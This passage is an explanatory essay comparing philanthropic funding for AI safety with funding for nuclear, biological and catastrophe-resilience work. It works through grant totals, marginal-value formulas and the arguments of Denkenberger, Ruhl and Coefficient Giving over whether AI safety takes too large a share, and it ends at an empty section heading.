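# Whether AI risk draws resources away from other catastrophic risks

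## The question and the sums involved

Global catastrophic risks are risks of worldwide harm, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence. Existential risks are the subset that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Private donors have long funded research and advocacy on these dangers. Since about 2015, some have also funded AI safety, meaning research, policy and advocacy that aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Their spending on AI safety has grown very fast, while private funding for work on nuclear risk has shrunk and some groups that plan for surviving a catastrophe have lost their main donor.

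Some people who follow these fields think AI safety now takes too large a share of the money. Others think it is still badly underfunded. A third group thinks AI makes war and pandemics more likely, so nobody can cleanly separate the budgets.

The comparison between AI and the older dangers became famous on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive; and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

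The statement did not rank the risks or mention a budget, and "alongside" could describe either an equal or a very unequal split of effort. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was a little more definite in the press release, saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI would need the same level of effort. He was talking about global cooperation, where governments matter most. Private donors have since given far more to AI safety than to nuclear risk.

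### Displacement and imbalance

The worry that AI "draws resources away" from other risks combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is displacement, which means that AI received money, staff or attention that would otherwise have gone to another catastrophic risk. The second is imbalance, which means that the next dollar would do more good in another field than in AI safety, whatever the cause.

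Displacement and imbalance can occur separately. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million a year to groups that work against nuclear war, and one year it moves $4 million of that to AI safety. This displaces nuclear funding, but if the nuclear groups had run out of good projects and the AI groups had many waiting, the move did some good and left no imbalance. Suppose instead that the founder dies and the heirs give the whole $10 million to opera. In the same year, a software billionaire who was never interested in nuclear war starts giving $50 million a year to AI safety. The nuclear groups are now turning away excellent projects while the AI groups struggle to spend what they have. The next dollar would do more on the nuclear side, which is an imbalance even though AI safety displaced none of the nuclear funding.

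The claims of displacement and imbalance need different evidence. Showing displacement means establishing what a donor would have done without AI, which requires looking at past grants and the donor's reasons. A claim of imbalance requires comparing what an extra dollar buys in each field now. Economists call this marginal value, as opposed to the average value of the dollars already spent. Past shifts in funding have almost no bearing on it.

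Many of the donors discussed here belong to, or are close to, effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out where giving does the most good. Its members usually judge a cause by its importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much harm the problem threatens and how likely that harm is. Tractability is how much of the problem extra effort would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets relative to its size.

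Neglectedness is a shortcut for estimating how far the next dollar will go. Donors tend to fund the best projects first, so a field with little money should still have good ones waiting. Budget figures are relevant to this test but hardly at all to the other two, which is a reason to read them carefully. A field may have little money because nobody has found much worth funding in it. It may also only appear underfunded, because someone counted foundation money but left out government money.

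### Who gives the money

There are few enough large donors to list. Most of the facts about the AI funders come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by Manifund, an online platform for public grantmaking.

- Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures.
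- The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune with Skype. Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026.
- Longview Philanthropy advises very rich donors and also runs funds of its own, including one for AI and one for nuclear weapons policy.
- The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company OpenAI. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and plans to give a great deal.
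- Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and the Astralis Foundation, a British one that pools money from more than a dozen donors, each hope to give around $100 million in 2026.
- Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation with four decades of nuclear grants behind it, describes itself as the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security.

### From $9 million to more than $1 billion

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. For 2019, the careers charity 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate about $40 million. The earlier estimate was meant to cover the whole field, while the later one covered only effective altruist sources, so spending may have grown somewhat more than these figures suggest. The total was uncertain, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for 2020 ranged from $10 million to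 $50 million.

By 2022, Open Philanthropy was spending about $73 million a year on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave roughly $7 million more. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, awarded perhaps $32 million between February and August of that year, but FTX went bankrupt in November and some of those grants may never have been paid.

Two ways of estimating total AI safety funding for 2024 give very different results. One starts from spending on climate change. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending against climate risk at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimated that this was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450–750 million for AI safety.

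The other way is to add up each donor's funding. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), according to its September 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. SFF gave $41 million across all its causes. Longview directed roughly $30 million at most, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small effective altruist fund, gave $5–6 million. The total is about $245 million.

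Some donors are missing from this sum, but it is hard to think who could have supplied another $200 million. The higher estimate would also mean that the field barely grew in 2025, a year in which its dominant funder doubled its giving. A figure of $250 million or a little more is the better guess for 2024. (Coefficient was appealing for new donors when it made the climate comparison, and the lower figure would have served it better, since climate would then have received at least 36 times as much.)

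The 2025 figures are clearer. Manifund's table entries for that year add up to about $566 million, including $409 million from Coefficient. Manifund got the $409 million by combining two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, which may include work outside AI. Coefficient's own figure for the year is $351 million, and its description of that figure does not mention policy grants. Using Coefficient's figure instead of Manifund's lowers the total to about $508 million.

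Other errors make the total too low. Coefficient does not publish every grant. Manifund's table leaves the 2025 entry for Astralis blank and omits the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that made $7.08 million in grants that year. A total between $500 million and $600 million seems a safe estimate, which is more than fifty times the 2017 estimate.

The expected figures for 2026 in the same table add up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, but this sum is much less certain. It includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by 1 November, and which counts work on biological defence, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as AI resilience. It also includes $200 million from Longview, based on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Some money is counted twice, because Lightcone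 Commons, a new grant round that expects to give $45 million, draws on several of the other donors in the table, and BlueDot Impact makes grants after receiving a large one from Coefficient.

Coefficient's commitments are the firm part of the 2026 total. Coefficient says it is on track to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year, and it committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. In a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff attribute about $1 billion to Good Ventures and expect more from dozens of other funders Coefficient advises.

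Money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient's $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, covers two years, and its $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, covers three. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation that can hardly spend it all at once. The Next Web reports that Coefficient will give away about $2 billion in 2026, around half of it to global health charities. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, which is less than Coefficient says it is committing to AI and biosecurity together. The most likely explanation is that the figures are rounded and some of the commitments will be paid in later years.

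The charge of displacement would be weak if the growth had come from people new to philanthropy, since they had no older grants to cut. But a July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Several of these established donors also fund other catastrophic risks, so they could have spent the money there. A stock market listing by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could bring in a different kind of donor.

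### A map of $2.879 billion

A much larger estimate comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture and a critic of what she calls AI doom. In October 2026 she published a map of the funding behind AI safety groups, which totaled $2.879 billion. Fortune (2025) gave her earlier estimate as more than $1 billion, much of it from a few donors that included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, who was then advising the White House on AI, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

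The new total adds together past grants, transferred capital and projected commitments, so it does not measure annual giving. The sum of past grants rises every year even if giving stays flat. Transferred capital is money that a donor has moved into an institution, which may then spend it over decades. If a tally includes both the transfer and the grants later made from it, it counts the same dollars twice. Projected commitments are money that donors have not yet paid and may never pay.

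A total of this kind is a reasonable measure of how much one network of donors has given or promised to the field, and its size is plausible. Manifund's own database of AI safety funding, Trace, lists more than 4,900 grants totaling $3.5 billion, the oldest from 2007. But comparing the $2.879 billion with another field's yearly budget is misleading, because it is not an annual figure. It makes AI safety look more than a hundred times better funded than nuclear philanthropy in the latest year for which a nuclear total is available. Comparing annual figures for both fields gives a ratio of about twenty to one.

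### AI safety beside the other risks

Twenty to one is still a big gap, and the nuclear figure used to calculate it is old. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes yearly totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a record of foundation grants. They fall from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, as the MacArthur Foundation prepared to leave the field. Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2022 was well over twice the 2021 nuclear total, so AI had overtaken nuclear risk in private funding before the 2023 statement listed them together.

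Nuclear funding may have recovered a little since 2021, but recent grants are small. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) covers awards to twenty organisations. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, a consortium of nuclear funders awarded $5.4 million in its first round, out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Even if nuclear funding had returned to its 2018 peak by 2025, AI safety would have received nearly seven times as much that year.

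For biological risk, the best annual figure covers a single donor. Coefficient committed $65 million to biosecurity in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The fair comparison is with Coefficient's own AI giving, which was a little over five times as large in 2025. The table below has to compare one donor's biosecurity grants with every donor's AI grants, which makes the gap look wider than it is.

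Resilience work is preparation to survive a catastrophe that wasn't prevented, such as planning how to grow food after a nuclear war. It has no field-wide funding total to compare with the others, and the figures available come from one fund, SFF. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for money that year by the work their websites describe. About $29.4 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. All other catastrophic risks together received about $161,000, with a possible range of $30,000 to $292,000 because some groups do several kinds of work. That last sum is a good guide to SFF's priorities but a poor guide to the size of the resilience field, because it includes other kinds of work and other donors may well fund resilience too.

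These sums are all philanthropic. They exclude money from governments, which spend far more on nuclear security than foundations do, and what AI companies pay their own safety teams.

| Field | Annual philanthropic money | Year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | about $566 million | 2025 | Eight funders, with some double counting |
| Nuclear risk | $27.2 million | 2021 | Foundation grants across the field |
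| Biological risk | $65 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving only |
| Resilience work | about $161,000 | 2025 | SFF only, and all risks other than AI and biology |

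## The case that AI safety takes too large a share

The people who argue this most carefully also think AI safety is important. David Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how people could eat if a nuclear war or a collapse of the power grid ruined normal farming. After ALLFED's main funder turned towards AI, Denkenberger (2025) appealed for donations in *ALLFED emergency appeal*. He wrote that AI safety should still get more money in total than resilience. But he thought resilience work had so little money that an extra dollar would do about as much good there as in AI safety. ALLFED's annual funding need was less than 1% of what effective altruists were giving to AI safety.

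He has held this view for years. In 2018, in *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes*, he called AI extremely important and said he did not want donors to cut its funding. But for a donor who has a fixed budget and already funds AI safety, the argument may well mean giving AI a slightly smaller share.

### Why the next dollar might go further in a small field

The argument depends on how quickly returns fall as a field grows. A common assumption is that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of spending solves about the same share of the problem. If two problems are equally tractable, raising spending on one from $30 million to $60 million then makes about as much progress as raising spending on the other from $600 million to $1.2 billion, at a twentieth of the cost.

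In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that many fields should behave this way. He considered fields made up of many separate, one-off problems, such as scientific research or lobbying for a set of policies. He reasoned that some of these problems cost thousands of times more to solve than others, and that sensible people start with the cheapest. Each further batch of solutions then costs about as much as all the earlier ones put together. He cited evidence that fit this pattern, including data on drug approvals and the history of research.

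The assumption leads to a simple formula. Let R be the size of a risk, meaning the harm it threatens multiplied by its probability. Let S be the amount a field spends. Let t be the field's tractability, meaning the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in spending would solve. Up to a constant, the total good the field does is

R × t × ln(S)

and the good done by one more dollar is the derivative of that with respect to S:

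marginal value = R × t / S

The expression R × t / S combines the three criteria effective altruists use to compare causes: importance (R), tractability (t) and neglectedness (1/S, where S is spending). The next dollar does more good in AI safety only if R × t / S is higher there than in the other field. If AI safety receives more money, its R × t must be higher by a larger factor than its spending is.

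Suppose, for illustration, that AI safety spends $600 million a year and nuclear philanthropy spends $30 million. The AI figure is at the top of the likely range for 2025. The nuclear figure comes from Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (2023), which estimated how much funding would remain after the MacArthur Foundation left the field. With these figures, AI safety spends 20 times as much, so the break-even ratio is 20. The table shows what follows from different beliefs about R × t.

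| AI's advantage in R × t | Where the next dollar does more good | Best split of the combined $630 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Nuclear, by a factor of 4 | $525 million AI, $105 million nuclear |
| 10 times | Nuclear, by a factor of 2 | $573 million AI, $57 million nuclear |
| 20 times | Equal | $600 million AI, $30 million nuclear |
| 40 times | AI, by a factor of 2 | $615 million AI, $15 million nuclear |

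The best split is the one at which the next dollar does equal good in both fields. Under this formula, that means dividing the money in proportion to R × t. AI safety gets at least five-sixths of the money in every row, so Denkenberger can hold without contradiction that AI safety should get most of the money and that the next dollar should go to another field. The sums in dispute are fairly small. Someone who thinks AI's advantage is tenfold should want to move $27 million to nuclear work, and no more.

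The break-even ratio rises with AI's budget. If AI safety receives the $1.85 billion that Manifund's table projects for 2026 and nuclear philanthropy stays at $30 million, the ratio will be about 60. AI's R × t has probably risen too, because AI systems have become much more capable, but budgets don't measure that increase.

Denkenberger had already made a formal version of the argument for resilient foods, which can be produced with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues accepted that AI was the larger risk. But they estimated that people had put less than $1 million into resilient foods as a response to catastrophe, most of it in volunteers' time. They concluded with at least 98% confidence that the next dollar spent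 on resilient foods would do more good than a dollar spent on AI safety after that field had already received $3 billion.

They also argued that nobody else would pay for the cheapest projects. Food companies and disaster agencies do not plan for global catastrophes, whereas the billions already promised to AI safety would cover any equally good project in that field. One example was a plan for converting fish-feed factories to make human food in an emergency. A price list that ALLFED published in November 2025 gives an idea of the sums: $100,000 to grow crops in a chamber that imitates a nuclear winter, and about $30,000 to continue student projects on getting basic power and transport from converted cars.

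Some nuclear policy projects are cheap too. Christian Ruhl wrote the Founders Pledge guide. He worked at the charity, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, until he joined Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team in June 2025. In an online question-and-answer session, Ruhl (2023) said that the United States and China had only one unofficial dialogue about strategic nuclear issues. He thought another would cost about $250,000 a year.

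### Donors who think alike

In the same session Ruhl complained that the large nuclear funders were "fairly homogenous in their worldviews", which left some important issues doubly neglected. He was concerned that when all the donors in a field think alike, they overlook the same issues. He did not think nuclear security should get more money than biosecurity or the risks from transformative technologies.

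Ruhl's evidence came from searching foundation grants for work on what happens after someone uses a nuclear weapon, such as stopping the war from escalating or feeding the survivors. At most one dollar in thirty went to such work, although the largest wars would do by far the most damage. He suggested several reasons, including that some donors care most about abolishing nuclear weapons and that others worry that planning for a nuclear war makes it look survivable.

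The same reasoning can apply to AI, where the money is more concentrated. MacArthur supplied about a third of nuclear philanthropy before it left the field. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the AI safety money in Manifund's table for 2025, and its main donor has since joined SFF.

Suppose AI's true advantage in R × t is 10, but every large funder believes it is 40. Together they would give nuclear work $15 million of the $630 million, when it should get $57 million. If funders made their estimates independently, some of their errors would cancel out. A group that one funder had turned down could also try another. ALLFED has had few other funders to try, because SFF provided most of its money for years and Open Philanthropy never gave it a grant.

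However, donors who think alike could just as easily be underrating AI. In that case, a wider range of views would increase AI's share. Ruhl's argument is a good reason to want more independent funders, but it doesn't show that the current ones give AI too much.

Under its policy of "worldview diversification", Open Philanthropy backs several different views of how to do the most good. It acknowledged that a donor who wants the best expected result, and doesn't mind the risk of achieving nothing, has a case for putting everything behind one best guess. It spread its money because several worldviews seemed plausible and because it expected strongly diminishing returns in any one cause. The formula R × t / S already includes diminishing returns, so using them as a separate argument for diversifying would count them twice.

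Founders Pledge recommends what it calls robust diversification, which means combining strategies that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances and favouring those that would still work if things went very badly. Founders Pledge applied this to choices within nuclear philanthropy, but it makes sense across fields too, because plans for feeding people after a disaster are most useful when efforts to prevent the disaster have failed.

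Denkenberger and colleagues describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding to it before it spreads, and surviving it. A disaster has to get through all three to end civilisation. If each layer independently has a one in ten chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. Halving the failure rate of any layer halves the total risk, so donors should look for the layer where that is cheapest. Denkenberger and colleagues think that this usually means funding the three about equally, and that survival currently gets the least funding.

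This works well for nuclear winter but less well for the AI outcome that many AI safety donors fear most, in which a system beyond human control kills everyone, because stored plans for growing mushrooms would then be useless. The plans would help in a lesser AI disaster, such as a cyberattack that shut down electricity and industry. Denkenberger relies on such disasters when he argues that resilience is worth funding even if powerful AI arrives soon.

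### Expertise that is slow to rebuild

The formula treats a budget cut as reversible. If a field's budget falls from $30 million to $15 million and then recovers, the formula gives the same marginal value as before. But in a real field, specialists may find other work during the cut without anyone training their successors, so the restored budget would buy less than the old one did. If so, keeping a small team together through a bad period is worth more than its output during that period.

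Nuclear security looks vulnerable in this way. Ruhl described an ageing field that few young people were entering, while China's growing arsenal was making Cold War theories of deterrence between two rivals less useful. The Founders Pledge guide retells a story in which the strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that his institute had the world's experts on ending a nuclear war, because two junior people there had spent a couple of days on it, which was more than the whole Defense Department had done. In a field this small, losing one good researcher matters. ALLFED halved its team in 2025 and put several projects on hold.

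It is less clear how long such losses take to repair, and the advocates have given evidence on both sides. Ruhl also said that the nuclear field was short of money rather than talent, and had plenty of people with transferable skills. Denkenberger and colleagues argued that work on resilient foods could expand quickly because the expertise already existed elsewhere, such as among biofuel researchers who know how to turn plant fibre into sugar. If money can bring in such people within a year or two, a period of low funding does modest damage. The argument that the losses last is stronger for skills that people can learn only inside a small field, such as nuclear strategy, or for personal contacts in foreign governments.

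### Whether returns fall from the first dollar

The case for small fields depends heavily on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. As S approaches zero, R × t / S approaches infinity, so the formula would rank the first dollar for almost any untried idea above the next dollar for AI safety, even if the idea is untried because it is bad. The formula is reliable only for a field that already has some spending and some results.

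Returns may also rise before they fall. People starting a new field often have to hire a team and work out their methods before they achieve anything. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that donors have less reason to expect diminishing returns from altruistic projects than firms do in a market.

A reviewer for The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, raised a similar problem with *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*. The reviewer wrote that the whole argument depended on logarithmic returns and that the paper had not tested any other pattern. The reviewer read the paper as describing an invention that would cost about $86 million. On that reading, there would be no new food until someone had spent the full amount, so the early dollars would be worth nothing. The reviewer gave the paper 40 out of 100 overall,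 while the other two reviewers gave it 80 and 65.

Denkenberger and colleagues replied that early research is cheap and makes later success more likely. For instance, they had recently made progress in working out which foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost. This is a fair answer for research, where a partial result is still useful, but it is less convincing for a pilot factory or a national emergency plan, which may be worth little if left half-finished. They also conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low.

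If returns fall from the start, even a small gift to ALLFED does a lot of good. If they rise first, a donor should either give enough to get the work past its early stage or give nothing, and small gifts that keep a struggling group alive may be the worst choice.

### Small budgets and missing projects

Donors may have looked at a field, found little worth supporting and moved on. The Founders Pledge guide acknowledges this danger and advises donors to look for undue neglect, meaning neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good a grant would do. It lists eight possible reasons why so little money goes to limiting a nuclear war after it starts. Some, such as a foundation's worries about its image, would leave good projects unfunded. Another is that nobody can control a nuclear war once it has begun, and if that is true, donors were right to stay away. Ruhl said that nobody knows whether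 it is true.

For nuclear work in general, a lack of projects is an unlikely explanation. Longview described a consortium of nuclear funders that had money for only about 8% of the promising proposals it received. Longview raises money for this work, so it has an interest in calling proposals promising. But even if three-quarters of them were poor, the rest would have cost three times what the consortium awarded.

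ALLFED's case is harder to judge. Several teams at Open Philanthropy discussed its request in 2025 and decided it didn't fit, but gave no direct reason. ALLFED quotes an older review by the researcher Nuño Sempere, who strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates of its own impact but thought the case for having some organisation in this area was relatively solid.

Tractability could easily outweigh the difference in budgets. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that, with logarithmic returns, tractability rarely varies between problems by more than a factor of about 100. The paper treats this as a narrow range, but it is five times the break-even ratio of 20. AI safety could lose its advantage in R if its research problems turned out to be nearly impossible, and nuclear work could lose its advantage in S if governments ignored everything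 outside experts told them. Founders Pledge's researchers have pointed out that importance and neglectedness are fairly easy to quantify, while the other influences on tractability are not. Budget gaps therefore tend to get more weight in these arguments than they deserve.

### What counts as spending

The break-even ratio of 20 uses annual philanthropic budgets. Denkenberger and colleagues used cumulative spending in their own model, reasoning that good projects already completed are no longer available to fund. Manifund's Trace database lists $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007. If foundations had spent $40 million a year on nuclear risk for 25 years, their total would be $1 billion, and the break-even ratio would fall from 20 to 3.5. Cumulative spending is the better measure for research, since its findings last, but annual spending is better for diplomacy and lobbying, which people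 have to keep doing.

Including government spending would change the ratio even more. Denkenberger and colleagues say that preventing nuclear war is "not neglected", because it receives billions of dollars a year. Adding just $2 billion of government money to the nuclear side brings the ratio down to about 0.3. The next dollar would then do more good in AI safety even if AI's R × t were a third of nuclear risk's.

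Government money should probably not count in full. Ruhl argued that government funding for outside nuclear experts is not designed to reduce risk and mostly supports existing weapons programmes and conventional wisdom. If a government dollar does as much good as five cents from a good foundation, the $2 billion counts as $100 million and the ratio is 4.6. A fair comparison would also include what governments and AI companies spend on AI safety, which would raise the ratio. Reasonable people can therefore get ratios anywhere from 0.3 to 20 from the same formula, even if they agree about the risks.

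Large state budgets can also make a donor's money more effective, because the donor can influence how they are spent. In the early 1990s, Carnegie and MacArthur paid for work on securing Soviet nuclear weapons that helped shape the Nunn–Lugar Act, under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,500 warheads. Founders Pledge estimates that the foundations contributed up to $10 million and the government more than $5 billion. Even if the foundations deserve only 10% of the credit, each of their dollars moved $50 of public money. That 10% is a guess, and this is one of the most famous successes in the history of philanthropy, so the average nuclear grant must do much worse. But the example shows that S in government and t for donors can both be high.

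Another problem is that the comparison depends on how broadly each field is defined. If work on limiting a nuclear war gets one-thirtieth of $30 million, or $1 million a year, the break-even ratio against AI safety becomes 600. But this compares one method of reducing nuclear risk with all of AI safety, and any small part of AI safety would look just as neglected if measured the same way. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the importance, tractability and neglectedness test is useful for screening causes but cannot be applied directly to particular projects.

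The objection about state spending applies less to resilience work than to preventing nuclear war, because disaster agencies rarely prepare for global catastrophes. The tractability of resilience work is much harder to judge, since no country has ever had to feed itself through a nuclear winter.

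## The case that AI safety is still underfunded

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money in AI safety and thinks the field needs much more. It gave two main reasons when it appealed for new donors in October 2025. Philanthropists had given $9–15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, which it estimated was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. It also said it could usually offer outside donors AI grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI grants of Good Ventures, its main donor.

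Coefficient is assessing its own field. It also advises other donors on AI safety, and it ended the appeal by inviting anyone who gives at least $250,000 a year to get in touch.

### The comparison with climate change

Newer figures suggest the 2024 gap was larger than Coefficient claimed. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024. AI safety probably received about $250 million that year. The gap has since narrowed quickly because AI safety funding has grown. The table compares ClimateWorks' 2024 estimate with AI safety funding in each year. Early signs suggest climate giving held steady or rose in 2025.

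| Year | AI safety philanthropy | Climate philanthropy as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 million | 47–74 times |
| 2025 | $500–600 million | 20–37 times |
| 2026 (projected) | about $1.85 billion | 6–10 times |

Coefficient's comparison with climate funding suits its argument, but other comparisons are possible. AI safety funding was about 20 times nuclear philanthropy in 2025, so a donor using that comparison could conclude that AI safety is overfunded. Neither ratio is enough to show whether it is, because marginal value is R × t / S and budgets give only S.

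If R means the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, the climate comparison strongly favours AI safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, which are 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from climate change. But most climate donors are trying to prevent heat, floods and crop failures, which are already happening and will harm many people without ending humanity. A donor who cares about those harms has no reason to use Ord's ratio.

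Philanthropy is also a small part of what the world spends on climate change. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts foundation giving at $6 billion in 2024 and global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025. Investors build solar farms because they can sell the electricity. They have much less reason to pay for research on whether a future AI system would deceive its makers, so the philanthropic ratio probably understates how neglected AI safety is compared with climate.

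### Why gaps persist beside a large funder

Coefficient gives hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it says good AI projects still need other donors because some groups can't take its money, or can't take much more of it. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff would like to make. For example, some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit for Good Ventures. A right-of-centre group also gains credibility in Washington from donors who share its politics, and a group that lobbies in Brussels benefits from having European donors.

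Many groups also want Good Ventures to supply less than half of their budget. An outside dollar then allows Good Ventures to add roughly another dollar, which Coefficient calls an implicit match. The second dollar isn't free, since Good Ventures would have spent it on something else. Let v be the good that a dollar does at such a group, measured in units of what Good Ventures' marginal AI dollar achieves. The two dollars together do 2v of good, and the foregone grant would have done 1, so the outside donor's net contribution is

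2v − 1

The outside dollar is worth 2 if the group is 1.5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, and 5 if the group is three times as good. Coefficient's range of two to five is therefore believable without spectacular discoveries, as long as its grantees really do limit how much they accept from one source.

Coefficient has also made mistakes that an independent funder could have corrected. It admitted being slow to act on the view that progress in AI was raising the returns to technical safety research. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, was already making grants in that area.

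In May 2026, someone who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund commented on Coefficient's recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour. He asked why such groups still lacked money when Coefficient had so much. A Coefficient staff member gave four general reasons: a group might be looking for other donors, its next project might fall below Coefficient's bar, it might have found new uses for money soon after receiving a grant, or it might be waiting for a busy grantmaker to look at it.

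Only some of these reasons support the case for more donors. A group that needs independent funding can't get it from Coefficient, and a group waiting for an overworked grantmaker could get money sooner from another funder. But if a project falls below Coefficient's bar, Coefficient thinks the money would do more good elsewhere.

The two-to-five range compares AI grants only with other AI grants, so it can't show whether AI safety is underfunded compared with other risks. If the best available nuclear grant does three times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal AI grant, an outside donor's AI grant could do more or less good than the nuclear grant, depending on where in the range the AI grant falls.

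The range may also have changed. Coefficient published it without showing a calculation, and has since roughly tripled its own AI giving. If returns are logarithmic, tripling a field's budget cuts the value of its next dollar to a third. Outside grants could then look better by comparison only because Good Ventures' marginal grants had become worse. Meanwhile, new donors have been filling some of the gaps. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes, more than double the previous year's amount.

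Coefficient's conduct is good evidence that it believes what it wrote. It told potential donors that they could make better grants than its main funder's marginal ones, a claim a foundation would have little reason to invent, and it then greatly increased its own AI spending. But Coefficient could still be wrong about a field it has spent a decade building.

### A few hours of capital spending

AI safety funding can also be compared with spending on AI itself. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $410 billion on capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Technology writer Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) put their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion as of the end of October. All AI safety philanthropy in 2025 equalled about 12 hours of the four companies' capital spending that year. The projected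 total for 2026 equals about 22 hours of their planned spending, so safety funding is growing even faster than capital spending.

The two sums cover different things. Capital spending pays for buildings and equipment, including Amazon's warehouses, and some of the increase reflects higher prices. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its budget to more expensive memory chips. The safety total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Correcting for these differences would still leave an enormous gap, because they are small relative to a ratio of several hundred to one.

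The ratio is a reasonable guide to how fast companies are building the hazard, but it doesn't show that the next safety dollar is well spent. If the four companies cut their capital budgets in half, the ratio would halve, but that alone wouldn't change the value of any safety project. The ratio would also be just as large if safety research were hopeless. Capital spending affects the marginal value of safety work only by changing R or t, for example by bringing dangerous systems closer or giving researchers better models to study.

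In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, recounts this proposal in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models an AI company that puts 50% of its computing power into making models more capable, 5% into safety and 45% into serving customers. Safety gets one-eleventh of the company's research computing, so reaching a third would mean more than tripling its share.

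Gan then estimates what extra safety computing would achieve, which the spending ratio does not show. In one scenario, the company has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe at full speed. Customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period of fastest progress, and the company uses the freed computing for safety, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the original chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly research reduces risk, which Gan took from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. When safety knowledge grows quickly without dedicated computing, extra computing achieves relatively little and slowing the research does more.

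Philanthropists don't control most of this money. A company can shift 10% of its computing to safety by changing a schedule, but a foundation buying the same amount of computing would soon run out of money. The spending ratio is therefore a better argument for regulating AI companies, or for funding people who campaign for that, than for a general increase in safety grants.

### What a whole society should pay

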